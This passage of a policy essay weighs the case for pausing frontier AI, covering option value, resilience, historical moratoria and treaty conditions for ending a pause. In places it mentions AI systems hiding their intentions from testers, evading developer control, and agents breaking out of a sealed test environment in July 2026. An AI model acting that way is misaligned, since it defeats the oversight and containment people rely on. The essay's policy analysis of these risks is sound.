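Gardiner, following John Rawls, thinks this reasoning applies when three conditions hold together:

- nobody has reliable probabilities;
- the chooser cares little about what the risky option might add to a guaranteed minimum;
- the risky option could end in a way that the chooser can hardly accept.

He adds that the threat must be realistic, so that a merely imaginable disaster doesn't count.

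Frontier AI arguably meets the first and last of the three conditions, but people disagree about the second, which concerns the gains. Someone who expects AI to cure cancer would lose far more by giving it up than someone who expects it to make life slightly more convenient. Sunstein himself warns against maximin where avoiding the worst case would eliminate large benefits or possible "miracles".

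The precautionary case for a pause is therefore much stronger if people can expect the pause to end, unless they think the technology will never be safe enough to use. A one-year pause postpones the miracles by about a year, so it comes fairly close to meeting Gardiner's second condition, while an open-ended moratorium might give them up for good.

Sunstein also shows that regulators don't always need to know the probabilities. If a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits could be anything from $150 million to $5 billion, the rule is worth having even at the low end. This method, *break-even analysis*, could justify many reporting and security rules, which cost little compared with a serious attack. It can't settle the argument about a pause, because the possible results of continuing range from enormous benefits to extinction.

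### When waiting is worth its cost

Economists have a more exact argument for delay. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that a choice that can't be undone deserves extra caution if more information is expected. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* uses the example of a forest that a government could preserve or clear for farming. Preserving the forest now leaves the government free to clear it later, but clearing it now removes the choice.

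Publishing a model's weights is similar, because nobody can recall the copies. Suppose, using invented figures in arbitrary units, that a powerful model has an 80% chance of being harmless, in which case publishing its weights would bring benefits of 100, and a 20% chance of being dangerous, in which case publishing would do damage of 300. Waiting a year would reduce the benefits to 90.

| Choice | If the model is harmless (80%) | If the model is dangerous (20%) | Expected value |
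|---|---|---|---|
| Never publish | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Publish now | +100 | −300 | +20 |
| Wait, find out which it is, publish only if harmless | +90 | 0 | +72 |
| Wait, find out nothing, publish anyway | +90 | −300 | +12 |

If the only options are publishing now, worth 20, and never publishing, worth 0, publishing is better. But if researchers can find out the truth within the year, waiting is worth 72. The extra 52 is the *quasi-option value*, the gain from keeping the choice open until the information arrives.

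If researchers learn nothing, the year of waiting loses 8. With these figures, waiting is worthwhile if the chance that the year's research will settle the question is above about 13%. That threshold is low, but it rises if the losses from delay are larger or the possible damage is smaller. The result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, since every line in the table is an ordinary average.

The option value argument, like a pause itself, depends on learning something during the delay. According to the OECD, there is nothing to gain from delay if the ignorance "cannot be resolved". Critics who say that no finding could justify lifting a pause are in effect claiming that the chance of learning is zero, and if they are right, the argument fails. Supporters who rely on it need a research programme that could plausibly produce an answer.

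They also need to get that answer without doing what they have paused. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish learning that requires development from learning that doesn't. Biologists can study a forest's medicinal plants while it still stands, but an oil company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether a field is worth developing. The 1974 result applies to cases like the forest. The case for some development is stronger when only development can provide the information.

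AI research involves both kinds of learning. Researchers can study how existing models work, or look for better ways to contain agents, without training anything more powerful. But Amodei complained that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from, which is the same problem the oil company has. Fisher and Hanemann add that the right amount of development depends on how much is needed to get the information. A few wells may be enough. For AI, that might mean allowing a few closely watched experiments during a pause, though someone would have to be sure that they were safe.

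Two recent economic models give different answers about how fast to adopt a risky technology, though both answers depend on learning about its risks. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, find that society should adopt such a technology gradually when it can learn about the risks over time. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster technological growth should lead to slower adoption. Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, assumes instead that regulators learn about harms by watching people use AI. This generally favours faster adoption because it reveals problems sooner, especially if people can reverse the adoption.

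Gans's result seems right for a customer-service chatbot, which a company can switch off, but applying it to a model that might help someone start a pandemic would be reckless. Both papers are also about how quickly people should adopt AI, so they are more directly relevant to rules for release than to a ban on training.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prepare for harm than try to forecast it. They mainly recommend *resilience*, a system's capacity to deal with harm, which they contrast with *nonproliferation*, or limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Resilience includes early-warning systems, legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and more technical expertise in government. Most of these measures would be useful whether AI is an ordinary technology or something much stranger, so governments can adopt them without settling that question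 first.

They also object to nonproliferation because it depends on one barrier. If a thief copies the weights, or a cheaper training method appears, the barrier fails, and a government that relied on it will have neglected its other defences. Restriction might also leave many products dependent on a few models, so that they share the same flaws. Microsoft Windows had this problem in the 2000s, when one worm could spread through a huge number of similar computers.

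*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay by the same authors, gives examples of resilience in practice. Software that automatically finds security flaws has outperformed people for years, and anyone can download it. Governments didn't restrict it, and defenders used it to repair their own systems. For biological attacks, the essay recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking access to dangerous materials, since an attacker with a chatbot's advice still needs supplies, equipment and practical skill.

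They admit the earlier adjustment was painful, and that for a while teenagers could bring down major websites. They also think schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from AI-assisted attacks now. Holding a model back for a few months could help defenders prepare, but openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so in their view restriction can't give defenders much more time than that.

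Barnett and Scher doubt that defence can keep up, because some technologies, notably biological weapons, seem much easier to use for attack than to defend against. Software has favoured defenders because a company can send a fix to millions of machines overnight, but no one can distribute a new vaccine that fast. Amodei agrees that attackers have a strong advantage in biology.

Resilience offers even less protection against a system that escapes human control. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that some measures they favour, such as encouraging open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They accept this risk because they consider such a system speculative, and they want policymakers to be ready to change course. Someone who thinks superintelligence is likely within a few years has little reason to accept it.

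The two authors also object to restriction for a reason that doesn't depend on whether resilience works. They argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and they count forecasts of AI catastrophe among them. It's fair to demand justification, but a company that builds a dangerous system also imposes its beliefs on other people, who may reasonably reject its assurance that the system is safe.

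Narayanan and Kapoor's practical test for restrictions is more useful here. They ask anyone who proposes an extraordinary intervention to say where it would stop, such as whether it would cover open models, every new release, or the movement of researchers between countries. They expect the demands to keep growing as AI improves if supporters can't answer. A pause with a vague scope is open to this criticism even if it has a clear exit condition.

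Still, a pause could help build resilience by giving hospitals the time they need to repair their systems. The bigger problem is that governments may not use the time. The authors concede that the United States has underinvested in resilience, partly because building it requires many agencies and legislators to cooperate, whereas restricting a few companies can take a single order from the president.

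### Which risks are now definite enough to regulate?

According to Amodei, it was unclear in 2023 and 2024 what form AI risks would take, so detailed safety rules would probably have failed to address them. Anthropic instead supported transparency laws, which would require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Legislators could then use this information to write narrower rules.

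He now considers four risks definite enough for binding rules: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws showed that frontier models could threaten banks and critical infrastructure. Bengio and colleagues also report growing evidence that criminals and government-linked groups use AI in real attacks.

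The other risks are less settled than his list suggests. Amodei writes only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI may not be far behind. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests couldn't rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. Those results are a reason for care, but they don't prove that the models can give such help. The July break-in made loss of control more concrete because regulators now have a recorded case with a known method and known victims, but it doesn't show that an AI system could permanently escape human control.

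Several of these measures are already law. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses *systemic risk* if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, including by simulated attack, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

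Under the European approach, regulators who can't specify a risk can still act on it by ordering the developer, who knows the model best, to look for risks and specify them. But the developer also has an interest in deciding that the risks are acceptable. Bengio and colleagues write that no established mechanism exists for checking such decisions before release.

California's legislators were more specific in SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. The law defines a catastrophic risk partly by its size, as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also names the ways a model might contribute, which include giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and evading its developer's control. Large developers must report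 critical safety incidents and publish how they manage these risks. The definition shows that legislators can name hazards and put numbers on the harm without agreeing on how probable it is.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amodei groups it with SB 53 and Illinois' SB 315 as transparency legislation, and thinks it is time to go further. He wants qualified outsiders to test for the four risks in every model above a compute threshold, and he wants the US government to be able to block the release of models that fail.

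He would limit this power to those four risks so that officials couldn't use it against a company for political reasons. But if testers found an unforeseen fifth danger, the government would have no power under his proposal to stop the release until Congress changed the law.

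## Would a temporary pause become permanent?

The precautionary case for a pause depends heavily on the pause ending. Matthew Barnett argued in 2023, in the Effective Altruism Forum's debate week, that a pause could last for decades whatever its supporters intended. (He isn't the Barnett of Barnett and Scher.)

### Why extension might be the default

Barnett defines an indefinite pause as legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years compared with an unregulated market and have no fixed, predictable expiry date, though they need not last forever. He put the chance that society would impose such restrictions at between 10% and 50%. That range includes bans that nobody called temporary, so it isn't an estimate of how often a temporary pause would become indefinite.

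He describes three ways it could happen. Governments could pass a lasting ban, as many have done for human cloning. They could extend a temporary pause, which is how he reads Germany's three-month nuclear moratorium of 2011. Or regulators could keep tightening the requirements until nobody could meet them. His example is nuclear power in the United States, where building a new plant is legal but capacity has hardly grown since 1990, partly because agencies could keep adding restrictions "without an obvious limit".

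Barnett thinks a pause would naturally be extended, mainly because nobody can prove that a new AI system is safe. Many people fear that a system will hide its intentions even when researchers examine it closely, and if so, good behaviour in tests proves little. He didn't expect companies to be able to provide strict proof of safety within six months, and doubted they could in decades, "or perhaps even centuries". Whenever the pause came up for renewal, officials would face the same lack of proof that had justified it.

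The people who start a pause may also lose control of it. Workers who fear for their jobs, or people who dislike change, might defend the ban whatever safety researchers had found. A pause can also create new reasons to prolong it. Chips and methods would keep accumulating, and this *overhang* might let capabilities jump almost overnight once companies could use it. A longer pause would make the jump bigger, so officials who expected this might delay lifting the pause or lift it very slowly.

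Barnett expected demands for regulation to grow as AI improved, and he was right about that. In 2023 hardly any politician wanted to ban superintelligence, and by 2026 there was a bill in Congress to do it. Governments have been much slower to act. Nautilus reports that, as of October 2026, the United States and China had both refused to slow AI through regulation.

The weakest part of Barnett's argument is the standard of proof. Regulators ask for evidence and precautions, not strict proof, before they let an aircraft fly or a medicine go on sale. A law that demanded strict proof would probably lead to the outcome he predicts, but a law with the ordinary standard might not.

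### Restrictions that last until AI is safe

Some supporters of a pause do want a standard close to proof, and wouldn't regard a very long pause as a failure. PauseAI US, the campaign group that Elmore runs, seeks a treaty to pause frontier development "until it's safe to proceed", as the host puts it in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic* (Shapira). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further and propose a treaty of unlimited duration. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), even they seem to want superintelligence eventually, once genetically engineered geniuses can help humanity through the transition.

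Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that the world would pause now if it were up to him. He also thought that "even decades might or might not be enough time to prepare", because preparation would require much better information security and breakthroughs in alignment whose timing nobody can predict. This is close to Barnett's guess about how long a pause would last, but they disagree about whether a pause that long would be worse than going ahead.

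One of Barnett's opponents in the debate week suggested that strong restrictions on dangerous AI could be permanent without ending progress, because experts could approve particular systems once they had good grounds to think them safe. Drug regulation works roughly this way, since the testing requirement has no end date but new drugs still go on sale every year. Barnett replied that he would accept permanent rules against dangerous AI if people knew how to write them, and that he was objecting to a halt on building the technology at all. Much of the dispute therefore depends on whether any advanced system could win approval, because if none could, the permanent rules would amount to the ban he fears.

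Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, wants to pause progress on frontier algorithms until both security and alignment are ready for more powerful systems, according to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026). Security is easier to check because simulated break-ins can test it. Alignment has no comparable test, so a pause on Christiano's terms could continue long after the companies had secured their models.

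### What it would take to keep a pause going

Barnett agrees that a long pause would give people more time for safety research and for working out good policy. But he expects each extra year to bring less of this benefit while the drawbacks grow, and the drawback that worries him most is enforcement.

Barnett compares enforcing a long pause to closing tax havens. Governments have a strong shared interest in closing tax havens, but the havens survive because a country can get rich by being one. A country that built advanced AI while others abstained could gain far more, perhaps becoming richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. Barnett concludes that holding every country to a long pause would probably require a world government, and perhaps wars against countries that refused to join it.

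Enforcement would also get harder as training got cheaper. Barnett used a published estimate of the human brain's computing power to argue that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That much computation cost roughly $1 million in 2023 and is a tenth of the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Nobody has shown that human-level AI can be trained with so little computation, and frontier models have needed far more, but training is clearly getting cheaper.

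If an international ban on producing computer hardware made it eleven times as expensive, the increase might not last. The price of computation has historically halved every two to three years, and if that trend continued, the price would return to its original level in seven to ten years. Better algorithms would offset the increase sooner by reducing the computation needed. Barnett cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. If the same pace held for frontier AI, the two trends together would cancel the elevenfold increase in about two years. This calculation is pessimistic about enforcement, because a ban on producing chips would presumably slow the fall in their price.

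Algorithms are harder for an enforcer to control. A small team can discover a better training method with modest equipment and publish it as a paper, so stopping this would mean policing what researchers write. Barnett thinks that only a global police state could sustain a pause for more than a few decades, though he says he is uncertain. He also thinks the damage might outlast the pause. In Germany, for example, people in the east still vote differently from those in the west more than thirty years after reunification.

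He adds that a pause would delay cures and prosperity. He also sees a small chance that humanity would never build advanced AI at all, though he doesn't find this particularly plausible.

If only a police state could keep a pause going for decades, most pauses should end long before then, because governments would rather give up the pause than accept one. When a reader made this objection, Barnett answered that about 26% of people already live in closed autocracies. That shows that repressive government is common, but not that rival autocracies and democracies would all submit to the same one. Barnett also says that readers may take his point about enforcement as a reason to think a long pause infeasible rather than terrible. But that reading counts against his prediction that pauses would be extended by default, because the pause would end, perhaps badly, when somebody broke it.

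Bostrom, a philosopher best known for his work on the risks of superintelligence, lists ways a pause could go wrong. One is that a brief moratorium becomes a permanent ban. He also warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would have been useful. He still favours a short pause before full deployment under many of his assumptions, so he evidently doesn't think every pause must become permanent.

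### Would the money come back?

A pause might also last because nobody could afford to end it. wolajacy (2026) makes this argument in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post of 30 November on the forum LessWrong. If models improve mainly because developers train them with more computing power, progress is driven by better chips and higher spending. Chips improve steadily over decades, a trend known as Moore's law. Spending is growing rapidly, but that growth depends on momentum, the cost of debt and the mood of the market.

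Today, better models attract money, which buys the computing power for even better models. A pause would break this cycle, and because investors are easily scared off, wolajacy expects it to cause an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest. Progress would then depend on Moore's law alone. So wolajacy concludes that a pause now could mean never developing superintelligence, and considers that worse than a moderate risk of extinction.

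AI funding looks fragile. Engelsberg Ideas' *The AI trade is too big not to fail* (2026) puts investment in American AI at more than $3.1 trillion, much of it from debt that depends on "unproven revenues". If governments forbade the next model, lenders counting on its sales would have good reason to pull out.

But a halt to training needn't stop sales of existing models. 80,000 Hours points out that businesses could keep finding new uses for them, and thinks today's models could still transform science and medicine. Under the hardwired pause that the two Berkeley professors described to Nautilus, factories would switch to chips that only run models, which could allow much of the industry to survive. Training would be harder to resume, though, because manufacturers would have to switch production back.

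A company could also try to keep its expertise together during a pause. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a company stop its own capability work and move its staff to alignment and products instead of firing them. If its rivals didn't follow, it would start training again. This plan handles a failed pause well but is less specific about how a successful one would end, because the restart applies only if rivals keep going.

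Even if investors did leave, the argument shows only that there would be a long delay, not a permanent halt. If the price of computation keeps falling at its historical rate, a thousandfold drop would take ten halvings, or 20 to 30 years. That would be a terrible wait for someone who needs a cure. Funding for AI collapsed in the mid-1970s and again in the late 1980s, and it recovered both times. A recovery might take longer now because the sums are far larger, but people also have much better evidence that the technology works than they did in 1990.

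Three weeks before that post, Grace had dismissed the fear that AI development would never restart, arguing that people wouldn't forget something so valuable. She compares people with this fear to someone on fire who doesn't want the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. She suspects that they trust their own society, but not the next one, to make the decision, and are willing to make a huge sacrifice to keep it for themselves. She admits that the fear seems so strange to her that she may be missing something.

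She may be missing that people can give up a technology they still know how to use. Germany closed its last nuclear power reactor in 2023, though German engineers still know how to run one. Her reply works well against the worry that a pause would lead to a loss of money or skill, but less well against the worry that it would lead to a lasting change in what people want or what the law allows.

### How earlier moratoria ended

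Barnett's list of past moratoria is evenly split between those that ended fairly soon and those that led to lasting restrictions. The first group includes the halts to recombinant DNA research in 1974, some genetic screening in 2013 and gain-of-function research in 2014. The second includes the bans on human cloning and on editing inheritable human genes, and the 1958 halt to nuclear tests, which collapsed in 1961 before a treaty banned most tests in 1963.

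| Moratorium | Stated purpose | Intended end | What ended or prolonged it | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, July 1974 | To assess the hazards of combining genes from different organisms | A conference, and procedures for containing the hazards | The conference backed resumption with safeguards in February 1975, and federal guidelines followed in June 1976 | 7 months to the conference, 23 to the guidelines |
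| US funding for some gain-of-function research, October 2014 | To weigh the risks and benefits of making certain viruses more dangerous | A new federal funding policy | The health department adopted a review procedure in December 2017 | 3 years and 2 months |
| US funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, May 2025 | To stop the work until there was stricter oversight | A replacement policy, due within 120 days | Officials missed the deadline | Longer than the planned 120 days |
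| Commercial whaling, agreed in 1982 and in force from 1986 | To protect whale stocks while scientists assessed them | A review by 1990 | Members never agreed to set new catch limits | 40 years so far |
| Older German reactors, March 2011 | To review safety after the Fukushima accident | Three months | Parliament made the closures permanent | Permanent |

#### Recombinant DNA

The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is the most encouraging case for supporters of a pause. The biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked for it in an open letter in *Science*, and researchers everywhere complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. It covered only the experiments Berg's group considered most dangerous, which Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes as work with animal tumour viruses and work that made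 bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs.

The letter set out a definite way for the pause to end. It asked for an international conference and a committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. NIH set up the committee in October 1974, and the conference met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. Its participants proposed that research go ahead with safeguards "tailored to the risks of specific investigations", as the National Academies put it.

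The scientists at Asilomar didn't know whether the hazards were real. The conference's summary, *Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975), says the meeting was held to review progress and discuss how to deal with "potential" biohazards. The scientists matched the precautions to their best guess about the risk instead of waiting for proof of safety. The safest experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice, riskier ones needed sealed facilities or bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab, and the most dangerous had to wait. NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978 as experience accumulated, whereas Barnett expects endless tightening.

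Local politicians did try to take over the issue. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, imposed its own three-month moratorium on the riskier recombinant DNA experiments, and then extended it. In February 1977 the council let the work proceed with extra safeguards, as a panel of citizens had recommended.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* doubts that Asilomar is a good model for AI, because commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, even if scientific rivals may be able to. There was some commercial interest at the time of Asilomar too, and Stanford University filed for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the moratorium. The difference is still real, because the amounts at stake were tiny compared with AI. But commercial pressure to resume is mostly a reason to expect an AI pause to break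 down early, and it doesn't make a permanent ban more likely.

#### Gain-of-function research

In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a virus or bacterium so that it spreads more easily or causes worse disease, usually to learn which natural changes to watch for. The US government stopped funding some of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS in October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories. It asked advisers to assess the risks and benefits, and planned to resume funding once it had a policy.

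That took more than three years. The policy required a special review of the riskiest proposals before the government would fund them, but it didn't declare the research safe either. To end the pause, officials only had to finish a procedure, which was easier than establishing that the research was safe, but they still took much longer than the scientists at Asilomar.

The issue came back after the Covid-19 pandemic, which some people blame on a laboratory accident. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend funding for a wider class of "dangerous" gain-of-function research until the government had replaced its oversight policy. The order allowed 120 days for this, but the deadline passed in September 2025 without a new policy. So a plan to end a pause when officials complete a task can fail just because they are late. The sequence also shows that a pause can end and restart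 when the politics change, which Barnett's two categories leave out.

#### Whaling

Commercial whaling is probably the best evidence for Barnett's argument. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, the body of governments that regulates whaling, voted to set all commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985–86 season. The rule required a comprehensive assessment by 1990 at the latest, when members would "consider" setting other limits. It didn't specify what result would oblige them to set any.

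The scientists developed a cautious method for calculating how many whales people could catch without endangering a stock, and the Commission accepted it in 1994. Members then insisted on agreeing on an inspection system first, and those talks broke down in the 2000s. By that time many governments opposed whaling on principle, however many whales there were. Whaling countries needed a three-quarters majority to change the limits and couldn't get it.

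This closely matches Barnett's warning that people with other motives may take over a ban. The whaling ban has never been complete in practice, however. Norway objected to the rule and resumed commercial whaling in 1993, and Japan left the Commission in 2019 to do the same. The rule is permanent, but the countries that most want to hunt whales still do. The AI equivalent would be a lasting ban that binds everyone except the most determined developers, which would be worse than either a real pause or no pause.

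#### German nuclear power

The earlier history weakens Barnett's German example. On 14 March 2011, three days after the Fukushima accident began, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month moratorium, and the authorities shut down the seven oldest reactors for safety checks. An eighth was already offline. None of the eight restarted. That summer, parliament withdrew their permission to operate and set closing dates for the remaining nine, the last of which shut in April 2023, a few months late because of the energy crisis.

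Germany's permanent exit from nuclear power came from an open parliamentary vote, passed by a huge majority soon after the three-month moratorium began, rather than from officials quietly extending the pause. Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power, and Merkel's government had postponed the closures only in late 2010. The moratorium interrupted that postponement. The accident changed the government's mind, and the moratorium gave it time to write the law.

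The case does support one of Barnett's points. In May 2011 the government's reactor safety commission reported that German plants were fairly robust. A separate ethics commission recommended leaving nuclear power within ten years anyway, partly because it thought there were safer ways to produce electricity. The technical review didn't decide the outcome, and a reassuring report on AI might not be enough to end a pause.

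### Why some pauses ended

Under the two research moratoria that ended, work could resume once better precautions were in place, without a finding that it was safe. That answers Barnett's argument about proof, at least where people can agree on precautions that would contain the danger. People could agree at Asilomar because a sealed laboratory can contain many different microbes. A sealed test environment for AI is a weaker precaution, as OpenAI's agents showed in July 2026.

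Whether a pause ended also depended on who wanted to resume. Molecular biologists were influential, had no good substitute for the new methods and helped to write the terms. Whaling was a small industry in most member countries, and Germany had other sources of power. AI companies are among the richest in the world, and governments want their products for economic and military reasons. In this respect, a pause on AI looks much more like the pauses that ended. A disaster could change that, as Fukushima did in Germany, by turning the public against the technology faster than its supporters could respond.

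How easily a pause ends also depends on who has to act. After Asilomar, scientists could resume work without anyone's vote. Ending the whaling moratorium takes a large majority of governments, so a minority can keep it in place indefinitely. The Sanders–Casar bill falls somewhere between these. Its pause would end when a new agency finished its work, much like the gain-of-function pauses, so it carries the same risk of delay.

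These cases don't establish a general rule. Excluding the 2025 restriction, two of the four moratoria in the table ended and two became lasting. Even if they were a random sample, and every underlying rate had seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that a temporary moratorium ends could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 85%. But they aren't a random sample, because people remember Asilomar for its success and opponents of a pause cite Germany for its failure. Hardly anyone counts the minor moratoria that ended on schedule, like the one in Cambridge, or the proposed ones that never started.

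The cases differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered. The moratoria that ended mostly covered research, while those that lasted covered established industries with substitutes, so a better-written exit clause might not have changed the outcome. Germany's moratorium had the clearest end date, but parliament overrode it in less than four months.

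## What conditions could end a pause?

Most people who propose a pause or ban on frontier AI also suggest how it should end. They usually name a goal, such as agreement among scientists, but don't say who would decide whether it had been met, which a treaty would have to specify.

### The endings that proposals name

The 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute proposed that AI labs and independent experts spend the pause writing shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Any system that followed the protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter leaves open who would choose the experts and whether the pause would continue if the protocols weren't ready after six months.

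Even the standard is unclear. Its wording is about how sure people must be, but the precedent cited in a footnote, an OECD principle that AI systems shouldn't "pose unreasonable safety risk", is about how much risk they should accept.

The letter also calls for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and rules on liability. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) admits that this wider work "will undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". The institute mainly hoped the companies would use the pause to agree on how to proceed more safely. A six-month pause could therefore have ended with safety protocols but no regulator to enforce them.

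The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence sets two conditions for ending a prohibition, scientific consensus and public support. Its signatories want the prohibition "not lifted before" both are met, so the conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. The institute doesn't define which scientists would count, how many would have to agree, or how anyone would measure public support. Its own polling found 64% agreement with the statement and 5% support for the status quo, according to thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. That polling measured support for a ban, so it doesn't establish how much support a government would need to lift one, or whether a poll could take the place of a vote.

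Holden Karnofsky's 2023 proposal had a more gradual ending. Under the worldwide pause he would have chosen, developers could resume once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and they would stop again before the risk became more than negligible. He thought that pauses and small advances might alternate for decades. Nobody would have to prove superintelligence safe before allowing a slightly stronger model, but developers would need a good idea of how capable the next model would be and confidence that they would spot early warning signs quickly. Karnofsky didn't put a number on "negligible" or say who would judge the risk.

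Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, suggest a longer list. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and their draft treaty would limit large-scale training and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. The conditions for lifting these limits might include the following:

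- alignment researchers have a record, several years long, of solving the problems they face;
- experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
- strong controls stop people from misusing powerful AI or spreading it;
- a globally monitored project is developing AI with due caution.

Political leaders might add other conditions, such as a solution to mass unemployment. The first condition is hard to interpret because Scher and colleagues expect far tougher alignment problems to appear only in advanced systems, which the treaty would forbid. Researchers could build a long record of success with weaker systems without encountering the problems that matter most.

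The draft's article on duration includes none of these conditions and gives the agreement unlimited duration. Members would hold a review conference every three years, and any amendment would need consensus on an executive council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. A technical body could adjust details such as the compute limits, but the council could veto its changes. In practice, the halt would end when the United States and China both wanted it to, and either could prolong it regardless of what the researchers had found.

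Scher and colleagues accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially. They still want a treaty that allows for a much longer pause, because leaders could decide later that a shorter one was enough. This is a sensible response to uncertainty about how hard alignment is, provided both governments would agree to end the pause early.

An earlier paper from the same institute is less specific. Barnett and Scher would lift a halt when humanity has "justified confidence" that developing advanced AI won't cause a catastrophe, which they think would probably take years or decades. They would leave most questions about a long moratorium until a short pause had begun, when many more people would be working on them. They are honest about what they leave open, but governments would have to stop before knowing what would let them start again.

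### Loosening a limit or ending the agreement

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) is the most detailed treatment of the problem. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich and Harvard, points out that earlier work on AI agreements mostly covered the restrictions, with little on how they would end.

He imagines that the NATO countries and China agree to cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, and that a few countries outside the agreement have some ability to develop frontier AI. No member can switch off another's data centres, so members comply mainly to protect their reputations. The cap would slow frontier AI without stopping it, because developers would keep improving their data and algorithms. His agreement is therefore closer to pacing than to a full pause, but negotiators could end either in the same ways.

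Finke distinguishes two kinds of ending. A *relaxation condition* loosens the limit by one step. Meeting the first such condition might, for example, raise a cap of 10<sup>25</sup> operations to 10<sup>26</sup>. A *termination condition* ends the agreement altogether. Finke treats termination as an extreme case of relaxation, because a high enough cap no longer restrains anyone. He favours a series of gradual increases. As with Karnofsky's small advances, a wrong decision then does less harm, because it allows a somewhat stronger model instead of removing every limit at once.

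He then proposes four criteria for judging a condition:

- *Accuracy* is how well the condition tracks whether people have actually dealt with the risks, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it.
- *Verifiability* is how easily everyone can agree that the world has met the condition, using evidence that all members trust.
- *Preservation of sovereignty* is how much freedom a government keeps to leave if it changes its mind about AI.
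- *Precedent* is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

A condition for ending a pause is rarely both easy to check and closely tied to safety. Anyone can check whether five years have passed, but that doesn't show whether AI development has become safer. Progress in alignment research is a much better indicator of safety, but experts could argue for years about how much has been made.

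Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. He assumes governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, when they accepted international inspections that would once have seemed intolerable. He also assumes they expect AI to raise economic growth substantially, so keeping a limit longer than necessary is expensive. Both assumptions make accuracy more important.

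The first assumption is weaker. Finke reasons that governments willing to negotiate an agreement would probably share this fear. But a government might also negotiate because it is losing the race, or because voters are angry about a cyberattack. It would then care more about checking on its rivals and being free to leave, so it would rate a simple time limit more highly than Finke does.

### Seven kinds of condition and how people could game them

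Finke rates seven types of condition against his criteria. The ratings are his own judgements.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stated condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
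| Joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be written later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

#### Endings without a safety test

A treaty with no stated condition can still end. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the members can end any treaty if they all consent. One member generally can't leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause, unless the members meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A member might also claim that circumstances had changed fundamentally. Finke thinks the likeliest such change would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. He gives this type a medium rating for accuracy because unanimous consent might reflect a real fall in risk. But a country could also withhold consent because the limits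 hurt its rivals more than itself. (His discussion calls the precedent for such treaties low, while his table calls it medium.)

An agreement with a fixed time limit expires unless its members vote to extend it. Developers who expect no extension can spend the final months preparing to train much larger models as soon as it expires. To prevent that, the members would have to restrict preparations as well as training, which would be harder to enforce than a limit on training alone. Lobbyists could also time their campaigns to the vote.

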